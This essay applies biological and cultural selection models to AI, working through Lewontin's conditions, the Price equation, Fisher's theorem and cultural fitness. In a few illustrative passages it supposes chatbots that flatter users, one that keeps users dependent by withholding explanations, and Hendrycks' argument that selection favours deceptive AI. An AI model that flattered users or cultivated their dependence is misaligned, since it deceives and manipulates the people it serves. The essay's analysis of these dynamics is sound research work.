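# What selection models of advanced AI should assume is optimised

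## What a selection model says and what it has to specify

A selection model explains changes in a population by differences in how many copies or descendants its members leave. Biologists developed such models to explain how species adapt. Researchers have since applied them to ideas, markets and technologies, and a small literature now applies them to artificial intelligence (AI). The models seem to fit AI because systems differ from one another, and developers copy and build on the ones that do well and retire the rest. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) uses such a model to argue that competition will favour selfish AI systems at people's expense.

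If the most copied AI systems come to prevail, they might be the best at helping their users, winning benchmarks, running cheaply or flattering whoever decides on the purchase. Each possibility leads to a different forecast. The idea of selection alone doesn't determine which is right, so whoever builds the model has to assume an answer, and often does so without noticing.

### Three conditions, and no genes

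Most later authors start from Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, where the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success, which Lewontin called differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

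As long as these conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin stressed that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including culture, and that individuals don't have to compete for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. By the same reasoning, AI products would still undergo selection in a market with room for all of them.

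Lewontin's wording of the heredity condition was slightly wrong. It requires success itself to be heritable, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that a trait can spread without that. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer brings an advantage. Lewontin's later version, from 1980, requires only that offspring resemble their parents.

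Facebook posts provide an example of selection without genes. Around 2010 the site had no share button, so users had to copy and paste or retype a friend's status update to pass it on. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) traced thousands of such posts through more than 460 million instances. One post began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers who agreed to post it for the rest of the day. Users copied one early wording more than 470,000 times. Across all versions of the post, 89% of copies were exact and 11% introduced a change, which provided variation. Some people wrote "the next 24 hours" in place of "the rest of the day", and the new wording persisted in copies descended from theirs, which is heredity. Variants also differed in success, and in 25 posts those containing "paste if you agree" were on average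 2.84 times as common as those without it.

Judging by the phrases that helped these texts spread, they were best at getting readers to copy them. As the health-care post spread, users wrote versions about beer and zombies, and others that attacked the government's health reform and circulated mainly among conservatives. The lineage (a variant and everything descended from it) prospered even as some of its branches dropped or reversed the original opinion.

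However, a variant can become popular without having any advantage. Adamic and colleagues compared their data with a Yule process, a mathematical model in which every existing instance of a text is equally likely to produce the next copy, and a fixed share of copies contain a change. Variants that get ahead early have more instances to be copied, so a few become enormously popular by chance. Most of the posts fitted this model well, and the researchers concluded that most variants were neutral, meaning that the edits neither helped nor hurt their spread. Biologists call change through luck in copying "drift". A large market share alone is therefore weak evidence that an AI system has a trait that selection favours.

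The Facebook case also differs from biology in that people sometimes edited a post on purpose to make it spread, whereas genetic mutation is undirected. Godfrey-Smith thinks selection can still act when variation is biased towards what works, although it then explains less of the outcome. That qualification matters a lot for AI, since engineers make most changes to their systems deliberately.

### Replicators and vehicles

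Two terms from the biologist Richard Dawkins, "replicator" and "vehicle", recur in this literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives his definition of a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A vehicle carries replicators and helps them multiply by acting on its surroundings. Genes are replicators, and organisms are their vehicles. The philosopher David Hull thought "vehicle" too passive and preferred "interactor". The same encyclopedia's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as an entity that meets its environment as a cohesive whole, with the result that some replicators multiply more than others.

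A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, shows the difference. In pretraining, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well across a huge collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model produces answers, people or programs score them, and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. After release, running copies of the model serve users. Developers or customers may also fine-tune the model at various points, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. On this picture, the file of weights is the replicator, which a computer can copy exactly, and the running chatbot is the vehicle. Users never see the file, but their reactions to the chatbot help determine how many copies of the file are made.

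Selection does not require exact copying. Godfrey-Smith argues that offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble individuals picked at random. The usual measure of this resemblance is heritability, the slope of the line that relates the average offspring's trait to the parent's. Any positive slope can be enough. Perfect replication is a special case, where the slope is one if there is no environmental noise. So a model trained from scratch on an older model's outputs can count as its descendant, even though it inherits none of its weights.

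### Four choices for the modeller

To apply a selection model to AI, a modeller has to specify what the population consists of, what passes from one generation to the next, how it passes, and what determines success.

A selection model has to specify what counts as a member of its population. A popular chatbot is millions of identical individuals if the members are running copies, but only one if they are released models. This choice can determine whether Lewontin's conditions hold. According to *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026), heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI systems, partly because models do not typically produce offspring by combining their parameters. Hendrycks finds the heredity condition easy to meet, because he counts any influence of earlier systems on later ones as heredity, even the reuse of a dataset or a training environment. These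 positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about trained models as parents of other trained models and the second is about designs that companies revise and imitate. A modeller therefore cannot take the population from one and the heredity from the other.

How a trait is transmitted limits what selection can build. The biologist George Williams counted hereditary information as an evolutionary gene only if selection for or against it was several times stronger than its own rate of change. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes a similar limit. Nothing changes without variation, but changes cannot accumulate if there is too much of it. If every training run creates a chatbot's manner from scratch, that manner will not improve over the generations, however much users like it. Recent models of AI make quite different assumptions about transmission. *Adapting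 the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares Darwinian evolution with a Lamarckian form, in which offspring inherit improvements that their parents acquired, and with a form that agents direct. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) places all possible programs on a branching tree, along which each system designs its successors. Movement on the tree goes only one way, so the model cannot represent merging two codebases or reusing part of an older system.

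A selection model has to specify the period over which it measures success. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that always split in two, one type every day and the other every second day. Each individual leaves exactly two offspring, so counting offspring per parent shows no difference between the types. But the faster type grows by a factor of 2 a day and the slower by √2, about 1.41, so the faster type takes over. Similarly, a family of AI models that branches every three months will outnumber one that branches once a year, even if every model in both families has two successors.

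### Three meanings of "optimised"

When people say that AI systems are "optimised" for something, they may mean realised fitness, a selection criterion or a pursued goal. Realised fitness is how many copies or descendants a variant actually leaves, relative to other variants. A selection criterion is the measure a chooser (a developer, a buyer, a benchmark or another AI system) uses to decide what to keep and copy. A pursued goal is what the system itself tries to bring about.

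A hypothetical company has two candidate chatbots. It trains both on approval ratings and treats the one with the higher ratings as the better product, so approval is its selection criterion. Users approve of 90% of chatbot A's answers and 80% of chatbot B's. The company releases both anyway and runs as many copies of each as demand requires. After a week, 40% of A's users come back, compared with 60% of B's, perhaps because B's blunter answers turn out to work. Before long B has more running copies, and if the company builds its next model on whichever chatbot has more users, that model will descend from B. B therefore has higher realised fitness, even though A did better on the selection criterion.

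If the company had released only the candidate with the better ratings, B would have left no copies. A selection criterion determines realised fitness only to the extent that whoever applies it controls the copying.

We can't tell from these percentages what B is trying to do. Suppose it aims to keep its users dependent, so it solves the problem at hand but leaves out the explanation that would let them solve the next one alone. Each answer looks fine to a rater and the users return, though nobody at the company chose that aim. Another chatbot with the same percentages might be aiming at correct answers. Hendrycks allows for this, listing both being useful and merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI system spread. He also warns against inferring intentions from success. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where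 a grazing animal will eat it, but the fluke has no plan to multiply.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, what spreads can also differ from what people want, because the number of a program's descendants, rather than its utility, determines the course of evolution. The paper recommends designing the fitness function so that it tends to produce utility, which requires someone with enough control over copying to do so.

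### Does "the fittest survive" predict anything?

An old objection to talk of fitness is that Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" is a tautology if the fittest are defined as those that leave the most descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* points out that biologists have all too often defined it this way. Hendrycks does something similar when he calls an AI system's degree of propagation its fitness. The definition is harmless as a way to record which systems have spread, but it makes the prediction that "the fittest AI systems will prevail" empty, because whichever systems prevail will count as the fittest. His argument has content because he names particular traits, such as deceptiveness, and gives reasons why they would spread.

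One attempt to avoid this circularity defines fitness in terms of design: x is fitter than y if x's traits better solve the problems that the environment poses. But nobody can list all these problems or weigh them against one another. It is also hard to say what makes something a problem except that it affects the number of descendants, and defining problems that way makes the definition of fitness circular again.

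The more usual reply is that fitness is a propensity, a probabilistic tendency to leave descendants in a given environment. An organism can be fit but have no young through bad luck, just as a glass can be fragile but never break. Fitness in this sense helps cause reproductive success but is distinct from it, so the claim that fitter variants tend to leave more descendants could turn out false in a particular case.

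Writing the propensity down has proved harder. The average number of offspring will not do. A lineage that doubles every year has grown fourfold after two years, while one that alternates between one offspring and three has grown only threefold, although both average two. The philosopher Robert Brandon therefore subtracted a correction:

$$A^*(O,E)=\sum_i P(Q_i^{OE})\,Q_i^{OE}-f(E,\sigma^2)$$

The sum multiplies each possible number of offspring *Q* by its probability *P* to give the expected number of offspring of organism *O* in environment *E*. The correction *f* depends on the variance σ² and on the environment, and Brandon left its form to be worked out case by case. Critics object that this makes the formula a template for many definitions. In 2013 Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a single formula based on long-run growth across all the lines of descent an individual might have,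 but it may give no stable value when populations fluctuate wildly.

A selection model of AI does not need a universal formula if it can estimate a system's chances of success without counting its copies afterwards. The estimate can come from the system's design, such as what each answer costs to produce, or from a trial in the relevant environment. The company with two chatbots could assign a small random group of users to each, measure how many return, and predict the two shares of use before the general release. If the prediction fails, the company learns that return rates did not decide success. Such an estimate holds only for the environment in which it was made. Competitors respond to whatever works, so a return rate measured against this year's rivals may be a poor guide once they have copied the feature that brought users back.

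## What selection maximises, and when it maximises nothing

To forecast how a population of AI systems will change, a modeller needs an estimate of each system's fitness and a rule for turning those estimates into a change in the population. Selection does not always push average fitness up to a maximum. In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect inheritance, and we can use it to work out when average fitness must rise and when it may fall.

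### The Price equation

Suppose a population contains several types of chatbot. Type *i* makes up a share $x_i$ of the population, each of its members leaves $f_i$ copies, and $z_i$ is its value for some trait, such as the average length of its answers. The mean number of copies across the whole population is $\bar f$. The change in the trait's mean follows in three steps:

1. After one round of copying, the descendants of type *i* make up a share $x_i f_i/\bar f$ of the population. A type that leaves 2 copies when the mean is 1.5 therefore increases its share by a third.
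2. Copies may differ from their parents. If the copies of type *i* differ from it by $\Delta z_i$ on average, the trait's new mean is the sum of $x_i (f_i/\bar f)(z_i+\Delta z_i)$ over all types.
3. Subtracting the old mean, which is the sum of $x_i z_i$, leaves the change:

$$\Delta \bar z=\sum_i x_i\left(\frac{f_i}{\bar f}-1\right)z_i+\sum_i x_i\frac{f_i}{\bar f}\,\Delta z_i$$

Relative fitness, $f_i/\bar f$, always averages 1, so the sum containing $z_i$ is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive here if chatbots with longer answers leave more copies. The Price equation is usually written in this shorter form:

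$$\Delta \bar z=\mathrm{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\,z\right)+\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{f}{\bar f}\,\Delta z\right]$$

The covariance is the effect of selection. The remaining term, where E is the population average, is the effect of transmission. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) points out that the transmission term weights each parent by its fitness, so a parent that leaves few copies contributes little to the change, however much those copies differ from it.

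The equation follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any trait and any cause of success. The biologist Alan Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, remarks that such statements have "the arid character of accounting identities", since they take the number of copies as given. To predict anything, however, a modeller has to explain why some types leave more copies than others.

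### Fisher's theorem and a population of two types

The trait in the Price equation can be fitness itself. The covariance between relative fitness and fitness is the variance of fitness divided by its mean, which gives:

$$\Delta \bar f=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f}+\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{f}{\bar f}\,\Delta f\right]$$

If the transmission term is zero, mean fitness rises by Var(*f*)/$\bar f$ in each generation. A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness cannot fall. This is a simple version of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. It requires that copies are of the same type as their parents, and that each type's fitness stays the same across generations, whatever happens to the rest of the population. Mean fitness then rises until only the fittest of the original types remains, even if a fitter type is possible.

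If two types start in equal shares, and one leaves 1 copy per member while the other leaves 2, mean fitness is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. Selection should therefore raise mean fitness by 0.25/1.5, or 0.167. Counting the copies gives the same result, because the fitter type now makes up two thirds of the population, which raises mean fitness to 1.667.

Now suppose 30% of the fitter type's copies revert to the other type. Selection still adds 0.167 to mean fitness. But the reverted copies make up 30% of two thirds, or 20%, of the new population, and each has a fitness of 1 instead of 2, which takes away 0.2. Mean fitness falls from 1.5 to 1.467.

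| | Share of the fitter type | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 1.5 |
| After faithful copying | 66.7% | 1.667 |
| After copying with 30% reversion | 46.7% | 1.467 |

If the same thing happens every generation, the fitter type's share settles at 40% and mean fitness at 1.4, where selection adds as much as reversion removes. If the fitter type started with a share below 40%, mean fitness would rise to 1.4 instead of falling to it. If half or more of the fitter type's copies reverted, the type would die out, even though its members would still leave twice as many copies as their rivals. A trait that helps a chatbot spread could disappear in the same way if developers retrained it out of enough of the chatbot's successors.

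In biology, selection and transmission often have opposing effects on mean fitness, because most mutations that affect fitness reduce it. But if developers improve each successor on purpose, transmission may raise mean fitness even when there are no differences for selection to act on. A rise or fall in mean fitness is therefore not evidence of whether selection is acting.

### Survival of the flattest

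Copying errors can also determine which type wins. A design may beat one that works better if its own altered copies still work and the other's mostly fail. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest".

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* gives a formula for a simple biological case. Imagine the possible designs spread out over a landscape in which height represents fitness. A population lives on a bell-shaped hill of height $f_{max}$ and width *s*, and mutation moves each offspring a random distance from its parent, typically of size σ in each dimension. In the long run the population on this hill multiplies each generation by:

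$$\lambda=f_{max}\left(\frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}}\right)^{d/2},\qquad \nu=\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

Here *d* is the number of dimensions in which designs can vary. When mutations are small compared with the hill, ν is close to zero, the fraction is close to 1, and the population grows almost as fast as its best member. Larger mutations put more offspring lower on the hill, and the loss compounds with each added dimension.

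Suppose there are two dimensions and two hills, too far apart for mutation to carry offspring between them. One has a height of 4 and is as wide as a typical mutation, so ν is 1 and its population grows by a factor of 1.53 per generation. The other is half as high but four times as wide, so its ν is 1/16 and its population grows by a factor of 1.56, and it eventually takes over. If mutations were a tenth of the size, the factors would be 3.62 and 1.95, and the high, narrow hill would win easily. The paper cites experiments on evolving viruses (Sanjuán et al., 2007) as confirmation that broad hills can win.

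In such a case, selection still maximises the growth of a lineage after its failed copies have been counted, but mean fitness does not reach the highest available value. The formula assumes that mutations are equally likely in opposite directions, which is reasonable for random changes to DNA but not for AI systems that design their successors.

### When fitness depends on everyone else

Mean fitness can fall even if every copy is perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

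Let the payoffs be numbers of copies, and let individuals meet at random and inherit their parent's choice. If a share *c* of the population cooperates, a cooperator leaves 3*c* copies on average and a defector leaves 1 + 4*c*. The defector's lead, 1 + *c*, is positive whatever the share, so defectors always spread. Mean fitness is

$$\bar f=1+3c-c^2$$

which is 3 when everyone cooperates and 1 when everyone defects. A few defectors in a population of cooperators are enough to start the decline, and mean fitness falls at every step. Selection takes the population to the lowest mean that any mixture of the two types could have.

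AI companies could face a similar choice over safety testing. A company that cut its testing might release sooner and win customers from its rivals. But if every company cut testing and the public stopped trusting AI products, they would all lose customers. Their products would then spread less than if none of them had cut testing, even though each company had done what brought it the most customers.

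Fisher knew that mean fitness could fall, and constructed an example himself. For decades, most population geneticists nevertheless took his theorem to mean that it never does, and so considered the theorem false except in special cases. In 1972 Price proposed the reading that is now standard, which is that the theorem concerns only part of the change in mean fitness. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) illustrates this with selfish individuals. Selection raises mean fitness by favouring them, but their spread makes the social environment worse for everyone, so mean fitness can still fall overall.

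The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the two parts with numbers. When the two types have equal shares, cooperators leave 1.5 copies and defectors leave 3, so the mean is 2.25. After one generation, defectors make up two thirds of the population. If each type still left as many copies as before, the mean would rise by 0.25 to 2.5, exactly as the variance formula predicts. But both types now meet fewer cooperators, so cooperators leave only 1 copy and defectors 2.33. This change subtracts 0.61 from the 2.5, so the mean falls overall from 2.25 to 1.89.

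For species that reproduce sexually, Fisher did the same calculation with alleles, the alternative versions of a gene. Each allele has an "average effect" β, roughly the change in fitness we would see if a randomly chosen individual carried one more copy of it. Fisher's theorem gives the change in mean fitness that would have occurred had all the average effects kept their initial values:

$$\Delta_F \bar W=2\sum_i (P_i'-P_i)\,\beta_i=\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar W}$$

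$P_i$ and $P_i'$ are the frequencies of allele *i* before and after, $\bar W$ is the initial mean fitness, and $\sigma_A^2$ is the part of the variance in fitness that the average effects account for. The factor of 2 appears because each individual carries two alleles of the gene. This partial change is never negative.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016) that selection can itself lower mean fitness, so a decline need not be due to other forces. When selection changes the frequencies of alleles, it also changes their average effects. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, selection lowers mean fitness by reducing the number of cooperators. The theorem could be read as describing selection in a constant environment, but that environment would have to include the mixture of types in the population, which selection changes.

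The prisoner's dilemma is an extreme case, and some forms of dependence on others are harmless, but there is no general replacement for mean fitness. Sahotra Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, considers it implausible that selection maximises any quantity closely related to fitness when fitness depends on others. In some models the population settles at a point of minimum fitness, where any nearby variant would do better, and then splits into groups that evolve in different directions.

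### Risks that everyone shares

So far, fitness has meant the average number of copies. When the environment varies, a type can have the highest average and still die out. Brennan and Lo modelled this in 2011, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* builds its comparison of evolutionary mechanisms on their model.

Each individual in a large lineage takes one of two actions, *a* or *b*. In a given generation the environment is the same for everyone, and it rewards *a* with probability *p* and *b* otherwise. Individuals who took the rewarded action leave *m* offspring and the rest leave none. The inherited trait is *f*, the probability of choosing *a*. A fraction *f* of the lineage will do so, and the lineage therefore multiplies by *mf* in some generations and by *m*(1 − *f*) in others. Growth compounds from one generation to the next, so the relevant average is that of its logarithm:

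$$I_p(f)=\log m+p\log f+(1-p)\log(1-f)$$

This growth rate is highest when *f* = *p*, meaning that the share of the lineage's members taking each action matches the probability that the action succeeds. This is called probability matching. Suppose *a* succeeds 70% of the time and a successful individual leaves two offspring. The table shows what happens to a lineage of 100 over ten generations if *a* succeeds in seven of them.

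| Probability of choosing *a* | Average offspring per individual | Size after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.40 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.32 | 49 |
| 70% | 1.16 | 228 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 100 |

Individuals that always choose *a* have the most offspring on average, but their lineage disappears the first time *b* is the right choice. A lineage that chooses *a* 90% of the time shrinks by half, even though its members average well over one offspring each.

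This depends on everyone facing the same risk at the same time. If each individual's luck were independent, about 70% of those choosing *a* would succeed in every generation, the lineage would grow by a factor of 1.4 each time, and always choosing *a* would be best. Average offspring would then be the right measure.

The loss from choosing the wrong *f* has an exact expression, too. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the environment's probabilities and the lineage's, a standard measure from information theory of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the lineage that chooses *a* 90% of the time, the loss of growth rate per generation, in natural logarithms, is:

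$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.9}+0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.1}\approx 0.154$$

Over ten generations this compounds to a factor of about 4.6, the ratio of 228 to 49 in the table. For small errors, doubling the distance from *p* roughly quadruples the loss.

Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, this model has a quantity that selection favours in the long run, which is growth across good and bad generations. Ranking lineages by average offspring instead would nearly reverse their order. Copies of an AI model may share risks in the same way, since a single security flaw or change in the law could take them all out of use at once.

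### Can we treat organisms as maximisers?

Biologists who study animal behaviour routinely assume that animals act as if they are trying to maximise their fitness. They work out which strategy would leave the most offspring, then check whether the animals follow it. Population geneticists, who know of counterexamples, have long doubted that theory can justify the assumption.

Grafen thinks those counterexamples miss the point, because mean fitness is a property of a whole population and no animal can choose it. Biologists instead have in mind an individual with a set of possible phenotypes (bodies and behaviours), one of which would give it the highest fitness. Mean fitness can fall whether or not individuals have that phenotype. When everyone defects in the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, each individual is doing the best it can against defectors, even though mean fitness is at its lowest.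 Conversely, Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, mention games in which mean fitness is at its highest but some individuals would do better in a different equilibrium.

Birch therefore distinguishes four claims that people make when they call selection a process of maximisation:

| | Where evolution comes to rest | Which way selection pushes |
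|---|---|---|
| Population | Mean fitness is at its maximum | Towards higher mean fitness |
| Individual | Everyone has the best available phenotype | Towards a state in which everyone has it |

None of these claims entails any of the others, as Birch (2017) argues in *Fitness Maximization*. Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project concerns the claims about individuals. It represents selection with the Price equation and design as an optimisation problem, in which an individual has to find the phenotype with the highest fitness in a given set. Grafen then proves links between the two.

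The links use two conditions. A population has no "scope for selection" if selection would not change the average of any heritable score we could assign to its members, which in practice means that everyone is equally fit. It has no "potential for positive selection" if no available phenotype would spread once someone adopted it. Grafen proves that a population has neither scope nor potential exactly when everyone has the best available phenotype. If everyone is equally far from the best, there is potential but no scope. If individuals differ in fitness, there is scope, and every gene's frequency changes by its covariance with relative fitness.

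The original proofs assume that there is no mutation, inheritance is fair, every individual faces the same problem, and others' behaviour doesn't affect an individual's fitness. A later version allows for social behaviour by replacing fitness with inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely related they are.

Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they show organisms to be maximisers, since a population can meet Grafen's conditions without being at a stable equilibrium, and vice versa. Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard example. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele resist malaria, those with two develop the disease, and those with none lack the protection. Having one copy is best where malaria is common, but when two people with one copy have children, on average only half the children have one copy. The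 population therefore settles into a stable mixture in which many people do not have the best phenotype. A population in which everyone had exactly one copy would meet both of Grafen's conditions, but the mixture would return in the next generation.

Grafen's links also do not establish that a population ever approaches the best phenotype. In evolutionary versions of rock-paper-scissors, each type spreads at the expense of the one before it and then gives way to the next. Every winner has higher fitness at the time, as the links require, but the population keeps cycling through the same types.

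Okasha and Paternotte object that the links would remain true in a world where genetic constraints prevented good design almost everywhere. Biologists who assume that animals are well designed are assuming that our world is not like that, and a theorem that holds in both worlds cannot support their assumption. Samir Okasha, a philosopher, developed the criticism in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Robert Wilson's review, Okasha concludes that the assumption needs empirical rather than theoretical justification. He also thinks we can treat an organism as an agent only if its traits evolved to serve a single goal. Some plants fail this test because genes in their mitochondria promote their own spread by making the plant male-sterile. Wilson replies that such unity comes in degrees, for organisms as for people, so it is hard to say when an organism fails the test.

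Defenders of the practice have since emphasised its usefulness. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that a fully general proof of maximisation faces technical difficulties, but argue that research on social behaviour would be more or less impossible without the idea. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, goes further and denies that biologists need organisms to be perfectly adapted. On this view, Fisher's theorem is valuable because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and fitness as its goal. Biologists can then derive predictions from that goal and test them, much as they use fractional numbers of rabbits to model population cycles without believing that fractional rabbits exist.

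The two sides agree on more than the argument suggests. Neither claims a proof that selection always produces maximisers, and Okasha and Paternotte allow that successful predictions could justify the assumption. But those successes concern animals and plants, whose traits selection has often shaped over a very long time, so they do not justify the assumption for AI. A model that treats AI systems as though they were trying to maximise the number of their own copies needs separate evidence that this predicts what they do.

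### What a modeller may claim

Birch suggests giving up the search for a universal principle and asking when selection would lead to the best available phenotype. The answer might specify a mating system, a mutation rate or a form of social life, and biologists could check whether those conditions held while a particular trait evolved. Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, determined by genetic details, before it reaches a final stop where no individual could do better by changing its behaviour. Mutation can eventually remove the genetic obstacles, but only if the environment stays the same for long enough. A market in which the leading AI products change every few months may never be stable for long enough for selection to get that far.

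For AI, the Price equation supports a more modest kind of claim, about whether a trait will increase or decrease in the next generation. Suppose half the chatbots on the market flatter their users in 20% of answers and the other half do so in 40%. The more flattering chatbots leave three successors for every two that the others leave, so their relative fitness is 1.2 and that of the others is 0.8. Selection then raises the average rate of flattery from 30% to 32%. If developers also retrain every successor to flatter in five percentage points fewer of its answers, the average falls to 27%. Flattery will increase in the next generation if retraining removes less than two percentage points and decrease if it removes more.

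That forecast covers one generation. The Price equation gives the change in an average but not the full make-up of the next population, as Grafen acknowledges, so it cannot forecast later generations on its own. The modeller has to estimate again how much flattery helps a chatbot spread, and the answer may be different once flattery is common. Users might tire of it, or come to expect it and leave any chatbot that disagrees with them. In either case, the average number of successors per chatbot could rise or fall, and the modeller has no reason to assume it will rise.

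## What changes when traits are passed on by learning

The Price equation applies to anything with ancestors and descendants, whether or not they are related by birth. People pass on languages, recipes and opinions by learning, and in the late twentieth century researchers began to model this process as cultural evolution. Instead of counting a person's children, these models count how many learners take up a trait from those who hold it, which is called cultural fitness. Developers also learn from one another's AI systems, so cultural evolution may be more useful than genetics for modelling AI.

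### How a trait gets from one person to another

People can't copy the contents of each other's minds directly, the way a cell copies DNA. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, uses songs as an example. A listener hears a singer perform in public, interprets the song using what they already know about music, and remembers some of it. When the listener later sings their own version, it may differ from the original because of changes introduced at any of these steps.

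People can learn a song from a parent, a friend or a stranger, but they inherit genes only from their parents. A childless music teacher can pass a song on to hundreds of pupils.

Learners also have preferences about what and whom to copy. Content bias is a preference for a variant because of what it contains. Nettle describes an experiment by Eriksson and Coultas in which participants chose which stories to read and favoured the more disgusting ones. Prestige bias is a preference for copying people of high standing, such as celebrated singers, and it can spread habits that had nothing to do with their success. Conformity bias gives the majority more influence than its numbers alone would. Suppose 60% of adults hold a norm, and each child adopts whichever norm is more common among five adults picked at random. About 68% of the children will then hold it, compared with 60% if each child copied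 one adult at random.

People may also improve what they have learned before they pass it on, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson call "guided variation". *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of fishermen who adapt their hooks to the local fish, partly by trial and error and partly by imagining how a different hook would work. Biased copying can only spread hooks that already exist, so it has no further effect once everyone uses the best one. Guided variation can keep improving hooks even if every fisherman teaches exactly one apprentice. In the Price equation, biased copying appears in the selection term and guided variation in the transmission term.

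### A norm that spreads while its holders have fewer children

Suppose 20 of 100 adults hold a norm of having small families. They have one child each, and the other 80 have two each. To keep the arithmetic simple, each child has only one parent, so there are 180 children. The holders' 20 children all adopt the norm. A quarter of the other 160 children also adopt it, from teachers or neighbours who hold it. That makes 60 holders out of 180, so the share of people who hold the norm has risen from 20% to 33%.

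| | Small-family norm | No such norm |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 20 | 80 |
| Children per adult (genetic fitness) | 1 | 2 |
| Learners per adult (cultural fitness) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Share of the next generation | 33% | 67% |

The Price equation gives the right total change with either kind of fitness, but it divides that change differently between selection and transmission. If we count children, selection lowers the norm's share by 8.9 percentage points and transmission raises it by 22.2, because many children end up with a different norm from their parents'. If we count learners, selection accounts for the whole rise of 13.3 points. Whether selection favours the norm therefore depends on whom we treat as a child's ancestor.

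If a quarter of the other children keep adopting the norm each generation, its share will settle at 50%, and the average number of children will fall from 1.8 to 1.5. If half or more adopted it, everyone would eventually hold it and the average would fall to 1. Something like this may have happened in history. Nettle mentions that people in modern industrial societies may have to trade having children against a successful career. If successful people are then imitated more, small families would spread, which some researchers have proposed as an explanation for why family sizes fell.

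It is harder to say what selection maximises when traits are passed on by learning. El Mouden, André and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, adapted the Price equation to culture because researchers had no agreed formal definitions of cultural fitness or cultural selection. The obvious counterpart of Fisher's theorem, that mean cultural fitness rises, fails in the small-family example. Mean cultural fitness falls there too, because each child takes up one norm or the other, so the average number of learners per adult equals the average number of children. In Nettle's model of singers, mean cultural fitness cannot change. Every learner has five teachers and the population stays the same size, so singers average five learners each whatever they sing.

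A trait with high cultural fitness may also fail to prevail if learners alter it. Nettle, one of El Mouden's co-authors, concludes that we cannot assume cultural evolution maximises cultural fitness, although the equivalent assumption about genes is generally safer.

Culture can of course help people survive and have children. To see when it will, Nettle considers a trait *g*, which is how far a person does the things that lead to many surviving children in their environment. If *w* is cultural fitness, the average of *g* changes by:

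$$\Delta \bar g=\frac{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\bar w}+\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{w}{\bar w}\,\Delta g\right]$$

Here β is the number of extra learners a person attracts for each additional unit of *g*. It is positive if people copy those who are healthy and have plenty to eat, and negative if they copy those who gave up having children for a career. The transmission term can also be positive, for example if people find it easier to learn to like nourishing food than poison. In that case, Nettle argues, cultural evolution deserves little credit, because earlier genetic selection produced the minds that push culture in a useful direction. Genes and culture may also push traits in opposite directions. The biologist Erol Akçay helped derive a Price equation that includes both kinds of inheritance in order to study such conflicts.

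### The same trend from opposite causes

Nettle's simulations show how little a trend reveals about its cause. They measure each song by its entropy, meaning how hard it is to predict the next note. Songs with low entropy repeat whole phrases and use few changes of pitch, which makes them easier to learn. In each simulation, 1,000 singers learn from five members of the previous generation, and this continues for 20 generations. Only the rules of learning differ:

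- In the first population, singers with simpler songs attract more learners, who on average reproduce the complexity of what they heard.
- In the second, learners pick their teachers at random but forget some details and fill the gaps with something more predictable.
- In the third, virtuosos with complex songs attract more learners, but the learners simplify what they hear, and this outweighs the virtuosos' popularity.

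Songs become simpler in all three populations, and the graphs of average entropy look almost identical. Selection causes the change in the first population, plays no part in the second and works against it in the third.

A steady rise in flattery among chatbots would be just as ambiguous, since it could come from customers' choices or from the way companies train each new model. To tell these apart, an analyst would have to compare each model with its predecessor, and the models that companies built on with those they dropped.

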